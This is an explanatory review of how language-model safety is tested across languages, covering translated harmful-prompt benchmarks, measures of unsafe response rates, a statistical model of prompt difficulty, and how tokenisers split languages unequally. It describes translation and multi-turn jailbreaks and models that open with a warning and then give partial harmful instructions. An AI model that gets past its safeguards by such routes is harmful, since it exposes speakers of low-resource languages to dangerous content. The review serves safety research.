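# Safety evaluation of language models across languages: tokenisation, internal representations and culturally specific harm

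## Safety training, safety tests and the gap between languages

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, a character or a single byte. A fixed procedure called the tokeniser splits all text into tokens before the network processes it. A multilingual model uses the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for all its languages, but it usually performs much better in English than in Swahili.

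Pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, is why models can answer in languages that their developers gave little attention. The network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and so picks up grammar, facts and languages. Most of that text is English. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) reports that English made up 92.65% of the pretraining data for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 89.70% for Meta's open model LLaMA-2, both older models. Chinese made up 0.13% of LLaMA-2's data. Even a small share of a huge corpus can be enough for a usable conversation.

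Safety training follows pretraining and teaches a model to recognise harmful requests and refuse them, as *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) defines it. Developers usually combine further training on examples of safe answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback (raters compare answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer) and red-teaming, in which testers try to draw out harmful answers so that developers can correct them. Most of this work is in English. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attributes the safety gap between languages to a mismatch between the two stages, because pretraining teaches a model to answer in many languages but safety training does not regulate its answers in all of them. Safety in the other languages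 then depends on cross-lingual transfer, in which a model applies in one language what it learned in another. Some transfer clearly happens, since models refuse many harmful requests in languages that had little or no safety training.

To define refusal, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sort answers into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance. They judge an answer by the help it gives, because a model can say that it will not help and then help. AI safety bodies from eight countries and the European Union saw this repeatedly when they tested two open models together. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports answers in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Swahili that opened with a warning and then gave partial instructions for the harmful act. Answers in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid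 a flat rejection, which would be impolite, so a program that searches for "I cannot" would miss some real refusals.

### How a safety test runs

Most multilingual safety tests follow the same five steps.

1. Researchers collect harmful prompts, nearly always in English, and often from an existing benchmark.
2. They translate each prompt, by machine, by hand, or by machine with human correction. A literal translation keeps the content unchanged. A culturally adapted prompt replaces the people, places, laws and idioms with ones that fit the target community.
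3. They submit every version to the model, commonly at a "temperature" of zero, a setting that removes most of the randomness from its choice of tokens.
4. A judge labels each answer safe or unsafe. The judge may be a native speaker, another language model (a judge model), or a classifier built for the purpose (a guard model). Many studies first translate the answers back into English.
5. They count. The unsafe response rate is the number of harmful answers divided by the number of prompts, and papers often call it the attack or jailbreak success rate.

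Labelling answers only as safe or unsafe is not enough when a model handles a language badly. Deng and colleagues added a third label, "invalid", for answers that are incoherent or unrelated to the question. Anyanwu and colleagues tested Qwen3 32B, an open Chinese model, in Yoruba, a West African language with about 42 million speakers. Only 1% of its answers were harmful, but this was because it rarely understood the prompts. It refused just 1% of them, and native speakers judged that it had understood 8%.

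### High-resource and low-resource languages

A high-resource language has plenty of digital text and tools for training models, and a low-resource language has little of either. The usual reference scale comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorts some 2,500 languages into six classes by how much unlabelled text and how many labelled datasets each has. The researchers counted Wikipedia pages to measure unlabelled text, and used two standard catalogues to count labelled datasets, which are collections with human annotations or translations.

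| Class | Name | Resources | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Virtually none | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Some text, almost no labelled data | Bhojpuri, Navajo | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Hopefuls | A small set of labelled data | Zulu, Swahili, Amharic | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | Bengali, Indonesian | 28 | 1.1 billion |
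| 4 | Underdogs | Much text, less labelled data | Korean, Vietnamese | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Winners | Much of both | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Joshi and colleagues' scale describes the public resources available in 2020, so it is only a rough guide to what a particular model learned from. Deng and colleagues instead sorted languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. They classed languages above 1% as high-resource, those from 0.1% to 1% as medium-resource, and the rest as low-resource. This makes Bengali a low-resource language, although it is in the upper half of Joshi and colleagues' scale. It also puts Vietnamese and Korean in different groups, although both are in class 4 on that scale. What a finding about "low-resource languages" means therefore depends on which languages the study included.

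Few safety datasets include languages from the bottom of the scale. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 papers and found that 89.7% of the safety datasets included at least one class 5 language, while 7.7% included one from class 0, which contains 88% of the languages.

### One prompt, two outcomes

Wang and colleagues describe an example from 2023 in which ChatGPT was prompted to play the arrogant son of a rich family and mock the lives of the poor. In English it refused, saying that it would be wrong to encourage disrespect towards any social group. In Chinese it played the role and said that poor people had simply not earned enough and should work harder.

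Several things could produce such a pair. The tokeniser may split one version into more pieces, each less meaningful, than the other. The usual measure of this splitting is fertility, the average number of tokens per word. Or the model may represent the request more weakly in one language, so that its internal state moves less along the refusal direction. This direction is the difference between the model's average internal states for harmful and for harmless prompts. In both cases the fault would be in the system under test.

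The difference could also come from the test. Translation may have altered the request. In this example, the English prompt is probably the translation, because Wang and colleagues took nearly all their material from a Chinese benchmark. Vij and colleagues had problems translating from English. English names left in the translated prompts produced mixed-language inputs, and machine translation into Cantonese repeatedly slipped into Mandarin.

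A harmful prompt can become harmless in translation, even when the translation is faithful. One of the prompts that Vij and colleagues used to test for copyright violations concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The annotators for Cantonese judged it by Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested for a violation. Local meaning also matters in the ChatGPT example, since people may reasonably disagree about whether a fictional character's sneering speech is harmful.

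Errors by the judge model can also distort the gap between languages. In the joint exercise, the judge model and the human annotators disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Often the judge model had accepted an answer because it began with a disclaimer. Wang and colleagues' human check allows a rough estimate of the effect on the gap. On a sample of ChatGPT's answers, their automatic judge rated 2.0% unsafe in English and 12.6% in Russian, a difference of 10.6 percentage points. Human annotators rated 2.3% and 8.7% unsafe, a difference of 6.4 points. The automatic judge exaggerated the gap by more than half, but the human annotators found one too.

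### The findings of 2023

Research on the gap grew rapidly from October 2023. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) reported that harmful requests to GPT-4 succeeded less than 1% of the time in English but 79% of the time through low-resource languages. In the same month, Deng et al. and Wang et al. published datasets that researchers still use.

Deng and colleagues built the MultiJail dataset from 315 English prompts, 15 from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and 300 from a red-teaming collection by the AI company Anthropic. Native speakers translated them into Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They were told to preserve the original meaning, so the translations are literal. Other native speakers checked a random sample, aiming for a pass rate above 97%, but errors remain. Including the English originals,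 the dataset has 3,150 prompts.

On prompts with no added text meant to defeat the safeguards, ChatGPT's unsafe response rate was 0.63% in English and averaged 10.19% over the other nine languages. For GPT-4 the figures were 0.95% and 5.96%. Deng and colleagues emphasise that ChatGPT's rate rose from 4.34% in their high-resource group to 11.32% in the medium-resource group and 14.92% in the low-resource group. They conclude that speakers of low-resource languages are about three times as likely to encounter harmful content as speakers of high-resource languages.

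That conclusion rests on three languages per group and, for ChatGPT, largely on Bengali (28.25%). Swahili (7.94%) and Javanese (8.57%) were both below Thai (18.10%), a medium-resource language, and Swahili tied with Vietnamese, a high-resource one. The evidence for a gap between English and the other languages is much stronger than the evidence for how those languages rank. Translation quality doesn't seem to explain the gap, at least not on its own, because machine translations of the same prompts averaged 11.15%, nearly the same as human translations.

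Wang and colleagues built the larger set, XSafety. It has 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, French, Bengali, Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and German), with 200 for each of 14 kinds of safety problem. Thirteen of the kinds come from the Chinese benchmark and one, on everyday physical safety, from an English one. The team translated the prompts with Google Translate, and professional translators then proofread them twice, changing 15.5% of the items in the first round and 3.4% in the second. The team removed prompts tied to Chinese places and culture and let the translators adjust wording that did not convey a harm in the target language, so XSafety falls between literal translation and cultural adaptation. Its content is also broader than MultiJail's, with insults, remarks by people in distress and multiple-choice questions about physical danger as well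 as requests for help with crimes.

All four models that Wang and colleagues tested gave unsafe responses more often in other languages than in English. The average rate was 8.0% in English and 22.9% in the other languages, with Bengali the highest at 47.0%. The rates also depend on the test. Both teams tested the same version of ChatGPT, which gave unsafe answers in Chinese to 2.2% of MultiJail and 8.1% of XSafety, and in Bengali to 28.3% and 37.4%. The direction of the gap has been more consistent than its size. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, reports that later work has consistently found models more vulnerable in low-resource languages.

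### Smaller gaps in 2026

Newer tests tend to report smaller differences. In the joint government exercise, which covered Mistral Large and Gemma 2, annotators rated an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Every language scored within about 10 to 15% of English. On privacy, however, English scored below the best of the other languages, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

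*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) reports a much smaller check. Gaikwad took 100 prompts from HarmBench, a standard English benchmark, and ran them on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. An open translation model translated the prompts, and a small guard model labelled the answers. Gaikwad then excluded 25 prompts about copyright because the model could reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones, so those prompts measured skill more than safety. On the remaining 75 prompts, the model gave no unsafe answers in English. Across the other five languages, it gave unsafe answers to 35 of 375 prompts (9.3%), with rates for individual languages between 6.7% and 10.7%.

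The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0013 on a one-sided test), although the calculation treats the five versions of each of the 75 prompts as independent. Of the 35 unsafe answers, 24 came from the 25 prompts that include a passage of context with the request. Gaikwad calls the result an existence proof and accepts that it cannot separate the effects of translation faults, labelling errors, limited pretraining and cultural framing.

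The 9.3% is not directly comparable with the 79% of 2023, although Gaikwad suggests that the lower figure is consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. The 79% is the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer in at least one of four languages; the rates for the individual languages ranged from 16% to 53%. The 9.3% is an average over every prompt in every language. The studies also differ in model, prompts, kind of judge and most of the languages. In Bengali and Hindi, the two languages that both studies tested, the rates are close, at 13.3% and 6.5% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 10.7% and 9.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

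The Yoruba figures need particular caution. The guard model marked 7 of the 75 Yoruba answers unsafe, and no Yoruba speaker checked them. Anyanwu and colleagues tested the same Llama model with native-speaker annotators and prompts written for or adapted to Nigeria. They found the opposite gap, with 34% of answers harmful in English and 11% in Yoruba. Their annotators judged that the model understood 8% of the Yoruba prompts.

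## How unsafe response rates are compared across languages

If a model gives unsafe answers to 20% of harmful prompts in Swahili, that rate gives Swahili speakers some indication of the risk of using it. Measuring how much safety the model loses in Swahili also requires its rate in English, which could be 2% or 20%. The 20% figure for Swahili also depends on which prompts the testers chose, how many answers they collected for each prompt and what the judge counted as unsafe.

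Unsafe response rates in English vary widely between models, and the order of languages from safest to least safe also differs. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) gives rates by language for eight open models on translated prompts from one safety test. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave unsafe answers 11.9% of the time in English and 1.2% in Dutch, while Olmo-32B gave them 4.1% of the time in English and 17.6% in Albanian. A Qwen model stayed below 1% in English, Albanian and Amharic.

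### Three measures

The raw rate is the share of all prompts in a language that get an unsafe answer. The difference from English is the language's raw rate minus the English raw rate, in percentage points. The conditioned rate is the share that get an unsafe answer in the language among only the prompts that the model answered safely in English.

These measures can rank the same two models differently. Suppose a tester gives 100 harmful prompts to two hypothetical models, A and B, in English and in Swahili.

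| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in English | 10 | 2 |
| Unsafe in Swahili | 28 | 24 |
| Unsafe in both | 8 | 2 |
| Safe in English, unsafe in Swahili | 20 | 22 |
| Unsafe in English, safe in Swahili | 2 | 0 |
| **Raw rate in Swahili** | 28% | 24% |
| **Difference from English** | 18 points | 22 points |
| **Conditioned rate** | 20 of 90 = 22.2% | 22 of 98 = 22.4% |

Model A is worse by raw rate, model B is worse by the difference, and the two are nearly equal on the conditioned rate. A Swahili speaker choosing between the models should look at the raw rate. A developer who wants to know how well English safety training carries over may prefer the difference. The conditioned rate fits an attack in which someone gets a refusal in English, then translates the prompt and tries again.

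Measuring only how much a model's unsafe response rate differs from its rate in English can make an unsafe model look safe. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) sorts ten models into four groups by how much their unsafe rates rose in low-resource languages. The group with the smallest rise, under 6 points, had high unsafe rates in every language, including English.

The conditioned rate has a different weakness. It ignores prompts that a model answers unsafely in English but safely in the other language, as Model A did with two prompts in Swahili. A third model might be unsafe on 30 prompts in English and 15 in Swahili, with 8 prompts in both groups. It would be clearly safer in Swahili, but its conditioned rate would still be 10% (7 of the 70 prompts it answered safely in English). Since the rate can't go below zero, it can't show that a model is safer outside English.

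Chance also inflates the conditioned rate. If a model answers prompts unsafely at random one time in ten in both languages, there is no language gap, but the model will still give unsafe Swahili answers to about one in ten of the prompts it answered safely in English. Testers can estimate the rate due to chance by asking the English prompts a second time and counting how many of those answered safely the first time are now answered unsafely.

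All three measures coincide when a model gives no unsafe answers in English. This was the case in Gaikwad's small test of Llama-3.1-8B.

Every measure also needs a rule for invalid answers, such as gibberish. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) credits earlier work by Shen and colleagues with separating how often a model gives a relevant answer from the share of relevant answers that are harmful. This separation matters because very different behaviour can produce the same raw rate of harmful answers. A model that always answers relevantly, and harmfully 15% of the time, has the same raw rate as a model that produces nonsense half the time and harmful text in 30% of its other answers.

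Excluding nonsensical responses creates another problem, because the prompts that remain are not a random sample. Apertus-70B, one of the models in *How I Aligned Your Model*, gets stuck in loops on most Amharic prompts. Its 9.0% unsafe rate in Amharic therefore covers only the minority of prompts it answered, which may be unusually short or simple.

### Conditioned rates in 79 languages

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) measured the conditioned rate for ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. The mean rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%, so even at the lower end, translation alone turned more than a fifth of safe outcomes into unsafe ones.

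The ranking of the models is much less certain. Migone calculated the rates under three conditioning schemes, which all estimate the same quantity from the same answers, and nine of the ten models changed rank.

The invented models A and B show how the choice of prompts to count can change which model looks safer, even when their answers stay the same. The table counts 90 prompts for A and 98 for B. A answered the extra eight unsafely in English, so they are probably hard prompts. (This assumes that A also answered B's two English failures unsafely.) B is in effect penalised for being safer in English, because the hard prompts stay in its count. A tester could instead count only the 90 prompts that both models answered safely in English. A's rate would still be 22.2%, but B's would depend on how it handled the eight hard prompts in Swahili. If B failed on all of them, its rate would fall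 to 15.6% (14 of 90), below A's. If it failed on none, its rate would rise to 24.4% (22 of 90), above A's.

Welo Data's report describes what appears to be an earlier version of the same study, also with ten models and 78 low-resource languages. The prompts came from existing collections, including MultiJail and HarmBench, and some were merely controversial or harmless. Commercial systems translated the prompts, people checked samples, and an automatic grader labelled more than 210,000 answers, or about 265 for each model in each language. The rate of unsafe answers was up to 25 percentage points higher in other languages than in English. Welo Data sells multilingual evaluation, so it has a commercial interest in finding a large gap.

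The report also found that the odds of an unsafe answer were 60–90% higher in two African language families, Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo, than in low-resource Indo-European languages. The relative difference in rates is smaller than the difference in odds. For example, if 25% of answers are unsafe, raising the odds by 75% brings the rate to about 37%. A language's usual order of subject, verb and object made no difference. Welo Data attributes the differences between families to how much training text was available in each.

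Migone's paper gives a reason to doubt this. It also finds that the risk is concentrated in certain language families, and that these are broadly the same families across models. But it warns that this shared ordering is confounded with degenerate translations, which are so garbled or repetitive that they no longer carry the original request properly. All ten models received the same translated prompts, so poor translation in one family could have shifted every model's results in the same direction. The shared ordering would then reflect the translator at least as much as the models.

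The differences between models are harder to explain this way, and remained significant under every control Migone applied. The study is therefore good evidence that models differ in which languages weaken their safeguards, but weak evidence that some language families are inherently riskier.

### Separating the model, the language and the prompt

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, took a different approach. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions from the same set of exam results. Here the models are the pupils and the harmful prompts are the questions. A safe answer counts as a correct one. The chance that a model answers a prompt safely in a given language is

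P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, large positive numbers give probabilities close to 100%, and large negative numbers give probabilities close to 0%. The terms in the first pair of round brackets describe the model, and those in the second describe the task.

- θ is the model's general ability to answer safely.
- δ adjusts that ability for one language. A negative value means that this model is less safe in the language than its English results suggest.
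- β is the difficulty of the prompt in English.
- γ is the difficulty that the language adds to every prompt, for every model.
- τ is the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this particular language, after the other terms have done their work.
- α is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are all fixed at zero, so θ is really the model's ability in English.

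In an invented example where α is 2, θ is 1 and β is 0, the chance of a safe answer in English is σ(2 × 1), or 88%. For the same prompt in Swahili, with δ at −0.2, γ at 0.2 and τ at zero, the sum inside the square brackets is 0.6 and the chance is 77%. Raising τ to 0.5, close to the typical size that Zhang and colleagues estimated, lowers the sum to 0.1 and the chance to 55%. A τ of 1 lowers the chance to 31%. The effect of τ also depends on α. For a prompt with an α of 0.5, raising τ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the chance only from 57% to 51%.

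To estimate the terms, the researchers ran all of MultiJail, in all ten languages, on 61 configurations of 16 models from five commercial families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek). They ran most of the models at several randomness settings. Many were small or fast versions, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and none is among the strongest models of late 2026. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, producing 1.9 million responses, which GPT-5.2 graded. On a sample of 300, its safe and unsafe labels matched two human evaluators' labels 93.2% and 96.6% of the time.

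The ten repetitions matter because a single answer is a noisy measurement. In a simulation where one underlying trait determined safety, the main statistical component captured 24% of the variation with one answer per prompt and 73% with ten. The real models also more often answered the same prompt safely on one attempt and unsafely on another in low-resource languages. A study that samples each prompt once is therefore least reliable in these languages, where the concern about safety is greatest.

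If every prompt is harder in Swahili by the same amount, a large γ and the same large τ on every prompt would give identical predictions, so the data alone can't separate them. To tell γ and τ apart, Zhang and colleagues chose anchor prompts, whose difficulty seems to change least between languages. They set aside prompts that nearly all or nearly none of the answers handled safely, compared the rest in English and each other language, and kept the 40 most stable. They held τ close to zero for these 40. For the other prompts, they assumed that most values of τ are small but allowed a few large ones.

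Choosing anchors this way works less well when many prompts become harder together. The researchers tested it on simulated data with known answers. When half the prompts had a gap, all in the same direction, 60% of the chosen anchors had one too, so choosing at random (50%) would have been better. With a mixture of directions resembling their real estimates, the figure was 27%. But those estimates came from the same anchors, so the researchers accept that the second test only checks consistency. If translation makes most harmful prompts riskier, the model could misattribute part of that general effect.

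δ and γ are similarly hard to separate. Only the difference between them affects the prediction, so if every language model does worse in Javanese, the data cannot show whether the language is harder or all the models are weaker in it. The split between δ and γ depends on the statistical model's assumptions, so γ is not a pure measure of how hard a language is.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well the model predicts whether unseen answers are safe. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen safe answer a higher chance of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. When they left out a whole language and predicted its results from the other nine, the model scored 0.875. Predicting from each configuration's average rate scored 0.701, and methods that need past results from the missing language scored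 0.5.

The score of 0.875 is not evidence for τ, because the model scores exactly the same without it. A prompt's special difficulty in a language cannot be estimated if that language is missing from the data, so the predictions rely on which language models are safer and which prompts are harder in the other languages. The comparison also omits an obvious baseline, each prompt's average rate of safe answers in the other languages, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from item response theory.

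τ does help when only scattered answers are missing, raising the AUC from 0.887 to 0.939. It was most often large in the lowest-resource languages: beyond the general effect of the language, 44% of the non-anchor prompts were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% in Swahili, against 17–27% in the other seven languages. The estimates of τ had almost no correlation with changes in token length and only a weak one with translation quality, although a few severe mistranslations produced some of the largest values.

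### Models that were least safe in English

Surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations had a higher raw rate of unsafe answers in English than in any of the other nine languages. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all 4 DeepSeek configurations and 2 of the 5 Claude configurations. The Grok configurations together gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. The gap was widest in the Grok versions that do not reason before answering, which gave unsafe answers 35.4% of the time in English and 18.8% in Bengali.

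The 22 configurations are not all independent cases, since several can be the same model at different settings. When Zhang and colleagues kept one configuration per model, 6 of 16 were least safe in English. That is almost the same proportion as before, and still far more than one would expect from the earlier finding that models are least safe in low-resource languages. The GPT models mostly fit that earlier finding and were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

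A model might appear safe in Bengali because it did not understand the question. To check this, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini mark which of Grok's answers in English and three low-resource languages (Javanese, Swahili and Bengali) showed a failure to understand. It marked about 2.2% of the answers in the low-resource languages. Removing them changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point, and the English rate remained 6 to 10 points higher than the others. The researchers also read 300 pairs of prompts and answers from the configurations that were least safe in English. They found detailed help in English and short refusals in the low-resource language.

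This rules out obvious incomprehension, such as replies asking for a translation or answers on an unrelated topic, but not subtler kinds. GPT-4.1 mini was instructed to count any refusal, and any engagement with the content, as genuine. A refusal triggered by one alarming word would therefore count as genuine even if the model had not understood the rest of the prompt. Native speakers judged comprehension in Anyanwu and colleagues' study, but none judged whether Grok had understood the prompts it refused.

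Zhang and colleagues then repeated the analysis on XSafety, with 3,080 prompts in ten languages, six of them new. They left out eight Gemini configurations because of API errors. Of the remaining 53, 22 were least safe in English. This total matches the earlier one by coincidence, since this group included eight GPT configurations that were not in the earlier group and eight fewer Grok configurations. The reversal therefore appears on both test sets, but a given model may show it on only one, so it is risky to describe Grok, or any other family, as generally safer outside English.

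The reversal also appears in XSafety, where most of the English prompts are translations from Chinese. This counts against one possible explanation for the reversal in MultiJail, that its prompts were originally in English and their slang and implied threats may work best in that language. Zhang and colleagues also argue that awkward translations are the same for every model and so should not affect only some model families. This is less convincing, because models may differ in how they respond to awkward wording.

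The researchers cannot explain what inside the models causes the reversal. They suggest that developers may have struck different balances between helpfulness and safety, and they propose studying refusal directions to find out more. Their study measured only the models' answers, not their internal states.

Newer models also show reversals on a different kind of task. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested whether AI agents fall for scams while working for a user. GPT-5.4 fell for 18.1% of the attacks in Chinese and 43.1% in English, while Gemini-3.1 fell for more in Chinese (52.5%) than in English (38.8%). Part of the difference may come from the tasks, because the two sets of scenarios are not identical (the English ones use dollar amounts, for example). Even so, the ranking of the two models depends on the language of the test.

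### Current commercial models

Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. Simply translating a harmful prompt was ineffective. Conversations over several turns worked much better, and in English they drew harmful responses more than half the time from at least one of the chatbots. The translation result is hard to reconcile with Migone's conditioned rates of 21.9% and above, but the two studies used different languages, prompts and graders, any of which could explain the disagreement. The conflicting results are a reason not to treat the success rate of translation attacks as a fixed property of commercial models.

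Anthropic tested its own 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, on harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, and reported minimal differences between the languages. The model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of the harmful requests. It refused only 0.06% of harmless requests, so the high rate did not come from refusing everything. All seven languages are in the top two classes of Joshi and colleagues' scale, so the result does not show how the model behaves in Swahili or Yoruba.

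Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page publishes capability scores by language. The lowest score listed is 97.4% for German, 94.0% for Swahili and 87.0% for Yoruba. These scores cannot replace a safety test, because a model with weaker Yoruba may fail to recognise a harmful request but may also be less able to help with one.

Overall safety figures can hide a change in a language that makes up a small share of the test. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. To see what such an average could hide, imagine a test with 90% of its prompts in English and 10% in Swahili. If the unsafe response rate falls from 4% to 2% in English but rises from 10% to 14% in Swahili, the overall rate still falls from 4.6% to 3.2%.

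The mix of harms in a test also affects the unsafe response rate. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relies on human labels, found that protection was weakest against jailbreaks and strongest against copyright and similar violations. A test with more jailbreak prompts would therefore have made the same models look less safe.

Unsafe response rates can also depend on which version of a product the testers use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two forms with different levels of safeguards. A separate filter can block a request that the model would have answered, and the filter may work better in some languages than in others.

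The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, said in a July 2026 brief that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 languages. It also said that tests for the most dangerous capabilities, such as advanced cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, are especially concentrated in English.

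## How tokenisers split languages unequally and what this does inside a model

Unsafe response rates show that a model behaves differently in two languages, but not which part of the system causes the difference. The tokeniser is an obvious possible cause, because it treats languages differently before the neural network processes any text. Developers choose it before pretraining and seldom change it afterwards.

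### Building a vocabulary

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. UTF-8, the standard encoding, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter and two to four for a character in any other script. Most current tokenisers start from these bytes and build larger units by byte-pair encoding (BPE):

1. Begin with a vocabulary of the 256 possible bytes.
2. Split a large body of training text at the spaces, then count how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs within the words.
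3. Add the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and replace the pair with that token throughout the text.
4. Repeat until the vocabulary reaches a size chosen in advance, now often between 100,000 and 260,000 tokens.

The tokeniser then splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order. Whatever has no merge stays as single bytes.

The main alternative, Unigram, instead starts with a very large vocabulary of candidate pieces, gives each one a probability, and repeatedly removes the pieces that contribute least to predicting the training text. It also stops when the vocabulary reaches a fixed size.

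Both methods fill a limited vocabulary with whatever is frequent in the training text. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) notes that developers normally train the tokeniser on the same mix of languages as the model, so high-resource languages have more influence on the merges. Suppose the text contains 990 English sentences and 10 Amharic ones. A pair of letters that occurs once in every Amharic sentence appears 10 times. A pair that occurs once in every fifty English sentences appears about 20 times, so BPE merges the English pair first.

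The Amharic greeting ሰላም ("selam"), for example, has three characters of three bytes each (E1 88 B0, E1 88 8B and E1 88 9D in hexadecimal). A byte-level tokeniser with no merges for Ge'ez, the script of Amharic, needs nine tokens for it, while the English "hello" may need one. A single merge of E1 with 88, the bytes that begin all three characters, would reduce the nine tokens to six. Three more merges, one to complete each character, would reduce them to three, and another two would make the word a single token.

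Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, trained BPE tokenisers with 50,000-token vocabularies on equal amounts of European Parliament text, changing only the share of French. With no French in the training text, French needed about 1.82 times as many tokens as English for the same content. With 25% French, it needed 1.17 times as many. Raising the share from 25% to 75% reduced the number of French tokens by only another 2.3% and increased the number of English tokens by 3.8%.

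Balancing the mix of training data would still not make token counts equal across languages. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 tokenisers, each on a single language, covering 97 languages. Even with the same amount of data and the same vocabulary size, the languages needed very different numbers of tokens for the same content. This is partly because a tokeniser that never merges across a space needs at least one token per word, and some languages use more words than others to write the same content. Allowing merges across spaces reduced the differences, as did choosing a separate vocabulary size for each language.

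### Fertility, parity and the byte premium

Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, is easy to calculate but hard to compare between languages, because the amount of meaning in a word varies from one language to another. Arnett and colleagues give the example of a single word in Eastern Canadian Inuktitut that means "They wanted to catch a walrus". Chinese is written without spaces between words.

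Tokenisation parity avoids words by comparing translations of the same text. The token premium of language A over language B is

premium = tokens for the text in A / tokens for the same text in B

and a tokeniser achieves parity when this is close to 1. Some papers call a different quantity the premium. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, divides one fertility by another. On o200k, the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-5, Amharic has 8.97 tokens per word and English 1.22, which gives a ratio of 7.36. This is the true token premium only if both versions have the same number of words. If the Amharic translation needed 80 words for every 100 in English, the premium would be 5.9.

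The byte premium compares how many bytes two languages need to express the same content. *A Bit of a Problem* (Arnett, Chang and Bergen, 2024) calculates it for 1,155 languages relative to English. It depends on how many bytes each character takes and how many characters the language needs. Burmese has a byte premium of 5.10. Amharic letters take three bytes each, but the language's premium is only 1.72 because a letter usually stands for a consonant and a vowel together, so a text needs fewer letters.

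Models that read raw bytes also treat languages unequally, because a tokeniser with no merges has a token premium equal to the byte premium. But the byte premium explains only a small part of the gap between the two greetings. "Hello" is five bytes and ሰላም is nine, a ratio of 1.8. The token ratio is nine to one because the tokeniser has the merges for English but not for Amharic.

Low token counts can also be misleading. Some tokenisers that are not byte-level substitute a single "unknown" token for text they cannot represent. *Inherited Weights* (2026) found that the tokeniser of Tucano, a Brazilian model, did this for as much as half of the text in non-Latin scripts. Its token counts would make it seem to encode those languages efficiently, even though it had lost much of the text.

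### From GPT-4 to the tokenisers of 2026

Two studies from May 2023 made these differences widely known. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 tokenisers on about 2,000 sentences translated into 200 languages. GPT-4's tokeniser used about 1.5 times as many tokens for Portuguese as for English, 3 times as many for Arabic and 15 times for Shan, a language of Myanmar. It split one Shan word for "you" into nine tokens.

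*Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) studied how unequal tokenisation affects users in 22 languages. Providers charge by the token, so some users paid up to five times as much as others for the same content. At the time, ChatGPT's prompt and response together were limited to 4,096 tokens. In a news summarisation test, most Telugu and Amharic articles left no room in the prompt for even one worked example. Such examples improved ChatGPT's results in most languages.

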